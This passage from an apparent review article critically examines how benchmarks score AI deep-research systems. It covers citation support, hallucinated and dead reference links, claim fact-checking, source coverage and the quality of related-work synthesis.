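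A claim can also match its source and still be wrong. SciFact, an older fact-checking dataset, labels as true the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Habel and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2011, but in 2024 Zhang and colleagues, with longer follow-up, reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A report that repeated the 2011 finding and cited that study would have perfect citation support. It is debatable whether the claim is now false, because the 2024 study counted conditions such as high blood pressure, which few people would call a serious event.

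Some true claims have no citation. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy. ResearcherBench would count that uncited sentence against a report's citation coverage, although hardly any reader needs a source for it.

### References that do not exist

ResearcherBench ignores pages that fail to load when it scores citation support, so Gemini Deep Research's score of 0.86 doesn't measure how many of its links were dead.

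*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts dead links in ten systems' stored answers to the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks. A program requested each of the roughly 23,000 links and, if the request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The paper calls a dead link stale if the archive has a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and hallucinated if the archive has no copy from any date.

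| System | Links tested | Dead links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
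| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research systems hallucinate links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep-research links, and OpenAI Deep Research had a lower rate than the average for ordinary search, so the result is mostly about one product in 2025. Gemini's problem is still serious, because it gave about 113 links per report and a typical report had around 15 that the archive had never recorded, compared with one or two for OpenAI.

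The four GPT models at the bottom of the table had about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, but could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

By contrast, about two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links were stale. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that it had retrieved real pages through an out-of-date index. Moussa and colleagues' ScholarEval retrieves its papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, so it has real references to copy.

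Link checks give only a lower bound on the share of bad references. A system can attach an invented title to a working address, such as a journal's home page or the page of another paper, and the link will still pass. Some websites show a "not found" message without sending an error code, so the check counts the page as live. Link checks also miss references without links.

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds too, which is harder to defend because the archive is incomplete. A real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated once the page disappears. They acknowledge this but argue that other choices make the rates conservative, such as excluding links where the website refused access, as sites often do to automated visitors. When they tried such links in a real browser, 99.7% worked, so the exclusion can't have hidden many invented pages.

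### Whether systems can repair their links

A system can run the same link check before it delivers an answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them revise their answers to 435 questions written by specialists. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

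The exact figures are a little doubtful. A separate breakdown of GPT-5.1's final answers lists 1.8% of links as probably hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% being dead. The program also could not classify about a fifth of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because a site blocked it or responded too slowly. But the improvement is large enough that these problems probably don't change the conclusion.

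Some of the gain may have come from citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question in this test, compared with 46 when Rao and colleagues ran it on the full question set without the tool. The model's ability also matters. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept returning links the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

The experiment measured whether links worked, so it can't show whether the new pages supported the claims. A model could replace a dead link with any live page on the same subject and pass.

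### Claims without a citation of their own

When a claim has no citation, DeepScholar-Bench uses the citations in neighbouring sentences. Han and colleagues have a language model find the earlier sentence that a claim depends on, anywhere in the report, and add that sentence's sources to the claim's own. For example, a report might cite a source for the statement that multi-junction solar cells exceed 45% efficiency, and later say that their layered structure explains the gain. A judge would then check the later claim against the same source.

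The model first sorts every claim into one of six types:

| Type | Description | Checked against a source? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation earlier in the same section | Yes |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | Restates or summarises the report | No |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| F | Needs a source, but the report gives none | No |

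A program then fetches the sources for types A to C, and GPT-5 mini judges whether they support each claim. Han and colleagues call the share of claims that pass "claim factuality". The name is misleading. The judge checks each claim only against sources that the report cites, so the older claim about ADHD medication would pass.

An unsourced falsehood would not lower claim factuality either. One example of type F is the claim that some solar panels can last 50 years without degrading, which the judge never checks. Such a claim does lower "evidence coverage", the share of all claims that belong to types A to C. But the sentence about photosynthesis lowers it by the same amount, so neither measure separates common knowledge from an unsupported invention.

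Tracing an uncited claim back to earlier sentences is only slightly more precise than taking all the citations within a five-sentence window, and it misses more of the right citations. On 131 uncited claims, 71% of the citations selected by tracing were right, compared with 68% for the window. Tracing recovered 74% of the right citations on average, compared with 80% for the window.

The automatic judge is a bigger concern. Two people labelled 100 claims and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported; the other 13 were apparently impossible to check. In the low-cost setting that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use, the judge agreed with the human labels on 77% of the 87 usable claims. Marking every claim as supported would have scored 94%. The judge must have failed to mark at least 15 of the 82 supported claims as supported, so it probably makes reports look worse than they are. It did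 better on a second set with deliberately falsified claims, where it scored 88.5%.

This amount of error should be too small to account for large differences between systems. Models without search scored between 1.05 and 2.29 out of 10 for "information integrity", which combines claim factuality with measures of the sources' relevance, reliability and variety. OpenAI Deep Research, tested on reports from August 2025, scored 7.14, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode scored 6.01.

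### Checking claims against the wider literature

A checker has to look beyond the report's own references to judge whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts it. This measures agreement with the published literature, which is a reasonable proxy for truth on most questions but can't establish whether a claim is true when nobody has studied the question properly.

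They first tested whether specialists could do this checking by recruiting doctoral students who had published in the relevant field. Each student wrote six research questions, which OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and an open system answered. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 claims per report, without help from an AI checker.

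A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. Some were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The others were real sentences that the researchers had made false, for example by changing a rate of about one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these items correctly, even though they knew that the batch contained tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

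Of the 143 hidden items, 120 were falsified, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The low score mainly shows that specialists accept plausible errors when they have to check many claims in a long report, not that they misjudge 40% of ordinary claims. There were also probably only about five specialists, since the test set has 15 reports and each specialist checked three.

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure they call audit-then-score, in which the answer key can change:

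1. An automatic checker, the "challenger", judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits a new label with its evidence.
3. An auditor compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The benchmark adopts the accepted changes, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

The original specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, facing a stronger challenger each time. Their accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The three rounds took about half as much expert time as the initial labelling, because fewer claims needed attention each time. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again, since the design does not separate that effect from the effect of the challenger's evidence.

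The strongest challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, a checker that Huang and colleagues built. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about each document before giving a verdict. With GPT-4.1, it matched the final labels on 83.4% of claims. Older fact-checkers, most of which rely on short search snippets, scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. That is no better than labeling every claim as supported, which would score about 59%.

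This kind of checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, and a long report can contain hundreds of claims, whereas Han and colleagues spent $0.50 to $1.00 on an entire report. Checking claims in groups of ten cut DeepFact-Eval's cost to $0.21 per claim, but its accuracy fell to 76.3%.

### Whether revised labels can drift

An answer key that changes in response to a checker could gradually absorb the checker's mistakes. In the first audit round, the specialists gave way on 4 of the roughly 23 hidden items where they were right and the challenger was wrong. They corrected eight times as many labels, 32 of the roughly 40 where the challenger was right and they were wrong.

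That ratio would get worse as the labels improved. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, 91% of them labelled correctly, auditors behave as they did in the first round, and a challenger's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A challenger that is right 73% of the time, about as accurate as the first one, would fix about 53 labels and spoil about 43. One that is right 60% of the time would fix about 43 and spoil about 63. These estimates rest on only four spoiled labels, but they show how a weak challenger could spoil more labels than it fixes. Huang and colleagues plan to start an audit only when a challenger beats the current benchmark on the hidden items, which should prevent most of this harm.

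The rule doesn't catch errors that the challenger and the benchmark share, because a claim is audited only when the two disagree. In the first round, the specialist and the challenger were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden items, and none of those labels improved. A later challenger may expose such errors, but all three challengers used OpenAI models and may have made some of the same errors.

Huang and colleagues' test of DeepFact-Eval on SciFact shows how this can inflate a score. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of SciFact's labels. The researchers then re-examined only the disagreements, decided that many of the labels were faulty, and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Some of those labels clearly were faulty, but a review restricted to disagreements can only raise the score, because it never examines cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. Part of the increase was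 also extrapolated from ten disputes, four of which experts decided in DeepFact-Eval's favour.

DeepFact-Eval's lead on its own benchmark calls for similar caution, because it was the challenger in two of the three rounds that shaped the labels. The hidden items are a fairer comparison because their answers were fixed in advance, and no rival checker beat DeepFact-Eval on those items either.

Huang and colleagues plan to use automatic auditors for most future updates. They will keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden items and bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. These precautions should reveal a general decline in accuracy, but are less likely to reveal drift on disputed questions such as the one about ADHD medication, because the hidden items are deliberate errors and narrow, easily confirmed facts.

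### Accuracy and citation quality in DRACO

DRACO scores factual accuracy and citation quality separately. Its rubrics have about 20 accuracy criteria per task, nearly all of them facts a report should state correctly. About five more concern citations, mainly whether the report cites primary documents such as a company's own filings.

"Accuracy" here therefore measures whether a report states the expected facts correctly, not whether everything in it is true. A system loses credit for leaving out an expected fact as well as for getting it wrong, so a short report with no errors could score badly. It loses no credit for a false statement that no criterion covers.

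The results below are for systems available in early 2026. The score weights criteria by importance, while the pass rate weights them equally and counts avoiding a fault as a pass.

| System | Accuracy score | Citation score | Accuracy pass rate | Citation pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 75.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 62.9% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 76.0% |
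| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 56.2% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 51.5% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7% | 42.5% | 38.8% | 55.6% |

Perplexity's own product scores highest on both qualities. The two scores rank the systems in the same order, except that the bottom two swap places. Finding primary documents may help a system get more facts right, or both scores may reflect how thoroughly it searches. The published averages don't show which explanation is correct, or whether the facts a system got right were the ones it cited properly.

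It is also unclear whether systems are better at facts or at citations. Six of the seven systems score higher on accuracy, but all seven have a higher pass rate on citations. One reason is that nearly a fifth of the citation criteria describe faults to avoid, compared with about 2% of the accuracy criteria. An empty report would avoid every fault, so it would pass roughly 19% of the citation criteria and 2% of the accuracy criteria.

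## Whether the right sources were found

A report can cite real papers accurately and still leave out the ones its reader most needs. Such omissions are hard to check for because several papers would often serve equally well. *ReCite* (2026), which presents a citation-finding system of the same name, gives an example from research on 3D human motion. One paper contrasts its method with the "global post-processing optimization used in previous work" and cites a method called GLAMR. The system suggested HuMoR, which also relies on that kind of optimisation. A program that looks only for GLAMR gives HuMoR a score of zero, though either paper would support the sentence. In *CiteGuard* (2025), human annotators also accepted alternatives to the papers originally cited.

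DeepScholar-Bench uses three automatic measures, each of which allows some freedom in the choice of papers. Patel and colleagues rule out having experts judge every paper a system might find on the live web, because it would cost too much.

### Relevance, coverage and importance

For the relevance rate, an LLM judge gives each source in a report 0, 1 or 2 marks:

relevance rate = total marks ÷ (2 × number of sources)

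A report with ten sources that earn 12 marks between them scores 12/20, or 0.60.

Reference coverage accounts more directly for papers that have good alternatives. An LLM judge sorts the references in the human-written section into important and not important. A reference is not important if the section could have omitted it or cited a different paper instead. If HuMoR is as good a choice as GLAMR, GLAMR is not important, and missing it does not lower a system's score.

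reference coverage = important human references that the system also cites ÷ all important human references

Document importance uses citation counts from OpenAlex, an open database of publications:

document importance = median citation count of the system's sources ÷ median citation count of the human references, up to a maximum of 1

The median keeps one famous paper from dominating the result. If a report's five sources have 2, 5, 40, 300 and 90,000 citations, the median is 40. The report scores 0.40 against a human median of 100.

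On the June 2025 set, Patel and colleagues obtained these scores:

| System | Relevance rate | Reference coverage | Document importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written sections | 0.585 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch (o3) | 0.629 | 0.187 | 0.124 |
| Search agent (o3) | 0.610 | 0.165 | 0.026 |
| Search agent (Claude) | 0.583 | 0.131 | 0.008 |
| Search agent (Gemini) | 0.583 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
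| Search agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.490 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| Search agent (Llama 4) | 0.445 | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| DeepResearcher (Llama 4) | 0.385 | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| STORM (Llama 4) | 0.218 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| OpenScholar (Llama 4) | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.659 | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, Gemini) | 0.602 | 0.181 | 0.006 |

The human-written sections score 1.000 on the last two measures by definition. They have about 11.5 important arXiv references each, so OpenAI's coverage of 0.187 means it found roughly two per section.

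These figures are not settled, because the benchmark's leaderboard gives higher ones. A day after Patel and colleagues first posted their paper on August 27, 2025, Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) gave OpenAI a reference coverage of 0.228 and a document importance of 0.176, with the other five scores unchanged. The five search agents also score higher on both measures there. Document importance is about 1.4 times as high for all six systems, as would happen if someone had changed the human median but not the reports. The top systems rank in the same order in both versions.

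### Three search services

The previous comparison of arXiv's own search with Parallel and Tavily, two commercial services, showed that the search tool affects citation support. It also affects which papers DeepScholar-ref finds:

| Models | Search service | Relevance rate | Reference coverage | Document importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude | arXiv | 0.586 | 0.167 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4.1, Claude | Parallel | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.017 |
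| GPT-4.1, Claude | Tavily | 0.550 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| Llama 4 | arXiv | 0.421 | 0.103 | 0.008 |
| Llama 4 | Parallel | 0.559 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Llama 4 | Tavily | 0.532 | 0.030 | 0.016 |

Parallel's papers were the most relevant with both sets of models, but its coverage was about the same as arXiv's. Tavily found fewer than half as many of the important papers, although with Llama 4 its sources were clearly more relevant than arXiv's. Finding papers on the right subject is evidently easier than finding the particular ones the authors needed.

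The comparison may be a little unfair to the two commercial services, because the scoring program counts only arXiv links. A service gets no credit for an important paper it returns from a journal's website.

### Why human references score only 0.585 on relevance

OpenAI's sources score higher on relevance than the references in published papers, but this doesn't show that OpenAI chose better papers. The judge sees only the title and abstract of each source, and authors cite many papers for reasons that don't appear there, such as having used their dataset or training method.

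When Patel and colleagues gave DeepScholar-ref the papers that human authors had cited and the judge had labelled important, supposedly the ones a good section must include, its relevance rate was still only 0.68 to 0.69. A score of 0.63 is therefore close to the practical maximum, and differences between the best systems on this measure mean little.

The relevance rate also depends on the human-written section, because the judge reads that section before marking each source. A system may therefore lose marks for finding a useful line of work that the human writers missed. The published prompt allows only marks of 0 or 1, but the formula assumes marks up to 2. With marks of 0 or 1, the rate could never exceed 0.5, so the actual scoring must have differed from either the prompt or the formula.

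The relevance rate does not depend on how many papers a system finds. A report whose only source is highly relevant scores 1.00, so the rate is only useful alongside a measure of coverage.

### Citation counts favour old papers

Citation counts carry some information, since a related-work section that cites only obscure papers has probably missed the work that defined its field. But papers need time to collect citations, and a section written in June 2025 may need to discuss a rival method from March. Replacing that rival with a well-known method from 2019 would raise the document importance score but make the section worse.

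Language models already lean towards famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the confirmed ones had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields in the study. Models also tend to cite older papers than people do. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that, for five of six models, this age gap was largest in citations that drew a contrast with other work, where it was about three years for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Recent competing work matters most in these citations, but document importance would score the older choice higher.

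Experts don't seem to choose by fame when several papers fit. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried to predict which papers review articles cite. Moving either highly cited papers or recent ones up the list of candidates generally made the predictions worse. This is evidence against using citation counts as a stand-in for importance, at least among papers on the same narrow subject.

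The human median in the formula is also in doubt. Patel and colleagues give it as 647.5 citations for arXiv references in one table, but elsewhere they report a median of 36 and a mean of 647.6, with the mean raised by a few references that have more than 10,000 citations each. Both possible divisors lead to results that are hard to believe. If the program divided by 647.5, a human reference list with the typical median of 36 would score about 0.06, half of OpenAI's score. If it divided by 36, DeepScholar-ref's score of 0.008 would mean that its sources had a median of less than one citation.

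On the November 2025 set, the o3 search agent scored 0.763 on document importance, 29 times its June score, while its reference coverage fell from 0.165 to 0.078. The document importance score of DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3 rose only from 0.008 to 0.054. Scores could rise somewhat if papers in the newly added fields cite less famous work, but that doesn't obviously explain why one system gained so much more than another. Document importance looks too unstable to support a conclusion about search quality, which is a problem because it counts toward the benchmark's composite score.

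### OpenScholar's missing links

OpenScholar's relevance rate is only 0.017, but this may reflect missing links rather than irrelevant sources. The grading program counts only valid arXiv links as a report's sources, and OpenScholar may often supply none. Patel and colleagues print one of its reports, written for a paper on using language models to design tax policy. The report's 15 references give authors, titles and journals but no links. One is Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on decisions under risk, a reasonable source for a sentence about irrational taxpayers.

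OpenScholar's reports average nine references, but a rough calculation suggests that only about 4% of the reports, or three of the 63, had links that the program could count. This assumes that reports without links scored zero and that OpenScholar's linked sources were about as relevant as those of DeepResearcher, which used the same Llama 4 model and had a relevance rate of 0.385. OpenScholar's score of 0.017 is therefore mostly a result of link format and is almost no evidence about its retrieval.

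OpenScholar's retrieval may still have been poor. Its main index stops in October 2024, so it would often miss papers from the months before the test. The sample report also attributes an economic simulation with two-level reinforcement learning to "Zheng, X." under an odd title, while DeepScholar-ref links to what appears to be the same work by Stephan Zheng. The model seems to have written this reference from memory. A fairer test would probably raise OpenScholar's score, but some of its references might still fail for valid reasons.

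STORM has a similar problem. Its sample report lists titles and years without links, so its coverage of 0.003 is also doubtful. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reuses the June papers but avoids this problem. It puts the 63 papers and everything they cite into a fixed library of 1,062 documents, and matches references by arXiv identifier or title. This makes the search much easier, because nearly every document in the library is cited by a paper in the test set.

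Counting only arXiv papers also leaves out much of the literature. About 63% of the references in the June sections are on arXiv, and the other 37% don't affect a system's coverage, however important they are. This matters less in the main test, where every system searches only arXiv, but the scores don't measure whether a system would find a key book or journal article.

### Which references count as important

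The accuracy of a reference-coverage score depends on the labels that decide which papers a system must find. To test these labels, Patel and colleagues asked doctoral students in computer science to choose a paper they knew well and name at least six important and six unimportant references from its related-work section. The students labelled 49.9% of the references important, but the judge agreed on only about half of those (25.7% of all the references).

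A system gets no credit for finding a paper that the judge overlooked. Correcting the labels could raise or lower reference coverage, depending on whether systems tend to find those papers.

Patel and colleagues also report 82% agreement between the judge and people on these labels, but that figure cannot describe the same data. If the judge wrongly called 24.2% of all the references unimportant, agreement could be at most 75.8%, even with no other errors. The judge also seems much less strict on the benchmark itself, where it labels about 11.5 arXiv references per section as important, out of the 14 or 15 that an average section would have. So the labels do little to separate essential papers from replaceable ones, and reference coverage is closer to a plain comparison with the authors' list than its definition suggests.

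### Exact and soft recall in RWGBench

Xie and colleagues' RWGBench measures exact recall, the share of the original authors' references that the system also cites, and precision, the share of the system's references that those authors cited. It also measures soft recall, which gives credit for suitable alternatives.

To calculate soft recall, the language-inference model that RWGBench uses for claim support compares the title and abstract of each paper the system cites with those of each paper the authors cite. As before, entailment earns full credit and a neutral relation earns half:

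pair score = probability of entailment + 0.5 × probability of neutral

Each of the authors' references is given its highest pair score with any of the system's citations, and soft recall is the average of these scores.

GPT-5.5 with dense retrieval, which matches papers by meaning instead of keywords, recovered 17.5% of the authors' references but had a soft recall of 0.879. Xie and colleagues conclude that many of its other citations are alternatives that fit the topic. However, more than half of the gap between the two figures comes from the scoring rule. A cited paper rated as certainly neutral towards a reference earns 0.5 for that pair, and most pairs of unrelated papers should be neutral.

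If an exact match scores 1, the 0.879 divides as follows:

| Source of the credit | Contribution to soft recall |
|---|---|
| Exact matches (17.5% of the references) | 0.175 |
| Half credit for the other 82.5%, which neutral papers would also earn | 0.413 |
| Credit above the neutral level | 0.291 |

The gap between exact and soft recall is 0.704. About 59% of it is half credit that a set of neutral papers would also have earned, and the other 41% or so may be evidence of acceptable alternatives.

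Even the 41% is probably too high, because soft recall scores each reference by its best match among everything the system cites. Adding a citation can therefore never lower the score. Papers in the test set cite about 25 references each, and GPT-5.5 found about four of them. Its precision was 0.104, which implies that it cited around 40 papers, most of the 50 candidates the search tool supplied. With 40 chances to match each reference, some high scores are likely.

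In the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 had higher soft recall than Qwen-2.5-7B (0.879 against 0.849), even though about nine in ten of GPT-5.5's citations were not on the authors' own reference list. Xie and colleagues had given Qwen that list with an ALCE-style prompt, and it cited 47% of the references and nothing else.

One paper's abstract hardly ever logically implies another's, so a high probability of entailment is more likely to reflect a shared topic. A shared topic is some evidence that a paper is a good alternative, but the paper that introduced a method and a paper that applied it may have very similar abstracts, and only the first is the right citation for the method's origin.

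One of the RWGBench test papers has an exact recall of zero and a soft recall of 0.984. That is far above the half credit a neutral list gets, so GPT-5.5 must have found papers that the inference model scored as very close to the ones the authors chose. An expert would have to read both lists to tell whether the papers it found could replace the authors' choices. In a small human check, soft recall agreed with people's judgments of which section was more useful in 13 of 17 comparisons. This suggests that soft recall can help rank sections, but not that a score of 0.879 means a section includes 88% of the necessary literature.

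GPT-5.5's low recall on the exact score was almost entirely due to the search tool. The 50 candidates from dense retrieval contained only 18.2% of the authors' references on average, and GPT-5.5 cited nearly all of those. With keyword search, the candidates contained 14.4% and GPT-5.5 cited 14.0%. GPT-5.5 itself was weak at rejecting unsuitable papers.

RWGBench also tests four models without giving them any search results, and all score zero on precision, exact recall and soft recall. They score zero because the program matches a citation marker such as "[7]" to the seventh paper on the list given to the model. Without a list, the markers refer to nothing, so a model that correctly named all the authors' references from memory would still score zero.

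### The authors' list as the standard or as one sample

A paper's own reference list is a useful standard because authors know their paper better than any judge, and reviewers had a chance to object to missing work. A program can compare two lists without a language model, so the result is easy to reproduce. Xie and colleagues keep the paper's list as their main reference for exact recall, while accepting that other lists are defensible.

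Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) argue in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* that a paper's own reference list is too imperfect to serve as the answer key. They collected 250 computer-science papers from June 2025 and had a language model rate how relevant each cited paper was to the paper citing it. Only 51% of the human references scored at least 60 out of 100, the level for substantial coverage of the same subject. The two best automatic rankings, cut to the same length as the human lists, reached 86% and 88%.

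The comparison favours the automatic rankings because both they and the judge's ratings were based on the full text of the citing paper and each candidate's title and abstract. The judge was instructed to assess overlap in subject, methods and aims, not the authors' reasons for citing a paper. The human references with low ratings include Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and PyTorch, software that many researchers use, though authors have good reasons to cite both. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge such reasons but find it hard to defend a list in which nearly half the references are of this kind. They did not check the judge's ratings against human ones, so the 51% figure is better evidence that topical relevance is too narrow a standard than that authors cite badly.

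They also find that 5.1% of human references share an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2% for the best automatic rankings. A system that doesn't know who wrote the paper should not have to reproduce this citing habit. The habit cannot explain the difference in relevance, because the references that shared an author were rated slightly higher on average than the rest (56 compared with about 51) and were too few to matter much.

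Recall is still worth measuring because a relevance score alone would not reveal that keyword search misses most of what authors cite. In their searches, keyword queries to academic databases never recovered more than about 15% of the human references, even with 100,000 results. Following the bibliographies of the papers found this way raised recall above 80% within 10,000 results. Ranking those results was much harder, and the best method placed only 22% of the human references in its top 100.

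Sahu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall and judged relevance together. This seems right for comparing systems, since a difference in taste is unlikely to explain why one system recovers twice as many of the authors' references as another on the same papers. But a recall of 17.5% does not mean that the system's list is 17.5% as good as the authors', because a second expert writing about the same paper would also miss some of their references. That expert's recall would be a more useful target than 100%.

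If a language model decides which alternative sources are acceptable, it may reward systems for citing papers that other models would also choose. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models and domain experts the same sets of real papers on one topic and limited how many they could cite. Models from different companies tended to choose the same papers, a pattern the study did not detect among the experts. If this tendency carries over to judging, using several models as judges might not help much, because even the best mix of models in the study left more than half of the excess concentration in place.

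## Whether the sources are turned into a good related-work section

Synthesis means selecting, grouping and framing earlier papers so that readers can see how the new paper relates to them. A system can find suitable papers and cite them accurately but still fail to do this. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, describes synthesis as identifying themes, comparing methods, exposing contradictions and pointing out gaps.

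*Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) gives a sample draft on building leaderboards from scientific articles. The draft explains that two earlier methods cannot produce a leaderboard because they extract an article's task, dataset and metric but not its results. It then says that the new work covers the results too. A summary would only describe what each method extracts, leaving readers to work out why the difference matters.

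### Nuggets and organisation in DeepScholar-Bench

Patel and colleagues measure synthesis with two scores. One is nugget coverage, for which a language model lists the essential facts in the human-written section and labels each one "vital" or "okay". GPT-4.1 then judges whether the system's section supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The published score is strict, so it gives no credit for partial support, and it weights vital and okay nuggets equally. A section that fully supports four of ten nuggets and partly supports three more scores 0.40.

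For organisation, GPT-4o compares the system's section with the human-written one and picks whichever is easier to follow. The criteria in the prompt include logical order, cohesive paragraphs, transitions and signposts such as headings, but exclude breadth, citation accuracy and depth of analysis. The program also swaps the order of the two sections, because an LLM judge may favour whichever comes first. The score is the system's win rate, and the published figures are consistent with counting a split verdict as half a win.

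These are the results on the June 2025 set, with the average length of each system's sections:

| System | Organisation | Nugget coverage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written sections | 0.500 | 1.000 | 497 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch (o3) | 0.857 | 0.392 | 864 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.857 | 0.384 | 617 |
| Search agent (o3) | 0.849 | 0.348 | 501 |
| DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1) | 0.809 | 0.348 | 735 |
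| Search agent (Gemini) | 0.706 | 0.277 | 395 |
| Search agent (Claude) | 0.698 | 0.307 | 499 |
| Search agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.556 | 0.265 | 404 |
| OpenScholar (Llama 4) | 0.309 | 0.278 | 483 |
| DeepScholar-ref (Llama 4) | 0.206 | 0.241 | 360 |
| STORM (Llama 4) | 0.119 | 0.183 | 381 |

OpenAI's system beat the human authors on organisation in the equivalent of 54 out of 63 comparisons, yet its sections contained fewer than two-fifths of the essential facts in the human-written sections. These results are compatible because the organisation judge is instructed to ignore content. Length doesn't explain the wins, since the o3 search agent did almost as well with sections about as long as the human ones.

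The doctoral students who checked the judge also tended to prefer how the systems organised their sections. They chose the generated section in five out of every seven pairs, although the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only seven pairs. The better systems plausibly do write sections that are easier to follow.

OpenAI's nugget coverage of 0.392 measures how well its sections covered facts chosen by one author, and another author might choose different ones. The students judged every nugget they saw to be relevant, but a reader may not need every relevant fact, so the score doesn't show that the sections lacked 61% of what a reader needs. A section can also cover a nugget without citing the author's source for it. OpenAI found only 18.7% of the important references, so it must have taken many of the matching facts from other papers or from the model's own knowledge.

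Both scores depend on the human sections as well as on the systems. On the November 2025 set, which adds other sciences, the o3 search agent's organisation score fell from 0.849 to 0.608, while its nugget coverage rose from 0.348 to 0.480. The scores of DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3 moved in the same directions. The systems need not have become better or worse, because authors in the added fields may write better organised sections that contain more widely known facts.

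### Structure and citation roles in RWGBench

A preference for one section over another doesn't show whether the two discuss similar things in a similar order. Xie and colleagues measure this with structure similarity. A program splits each section into blocks of text and uses SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to estimate how similar any two blocks are. It then pairs blocks from the two sections so as to get the highest total similarity, without rearranging either section. If that total is *L*, the score is:

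structure similarity = 2*L* ÷ (blocks in the system's section + blocks in the human-written section)

Suppose the human author discusses sparse attention, then memory compression, then retrieval, and SciBERT gives 0.9 to two blocks on the same subject and 0.6 to two blocks on different subjects within computer science. A system that covers the three subjects in the same order scores 2 × 2.7 ÷ 6, or 0.90. If it swaps the first two, the best pairing adds up to 2.1 and the score is 0.70. Three blocks on three other computer science subjects would still score 0.60.

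The figures in this example are invented, but the real scores seem to have a similar floor. All 52 combinations of model, method and search tool scored between 0.525 and 0.632. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.628 without any search results, nearly the highest in that range.

Citation-frame alignment compares what the citations are for. A classifier gives each citation one or more of seven roles: motivation, background, use, extension, similarity, difference and future work. The program counts each role in both sections and calculates:

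alignment for one role = 2 × the smaller count ÷ the sum of the two counts

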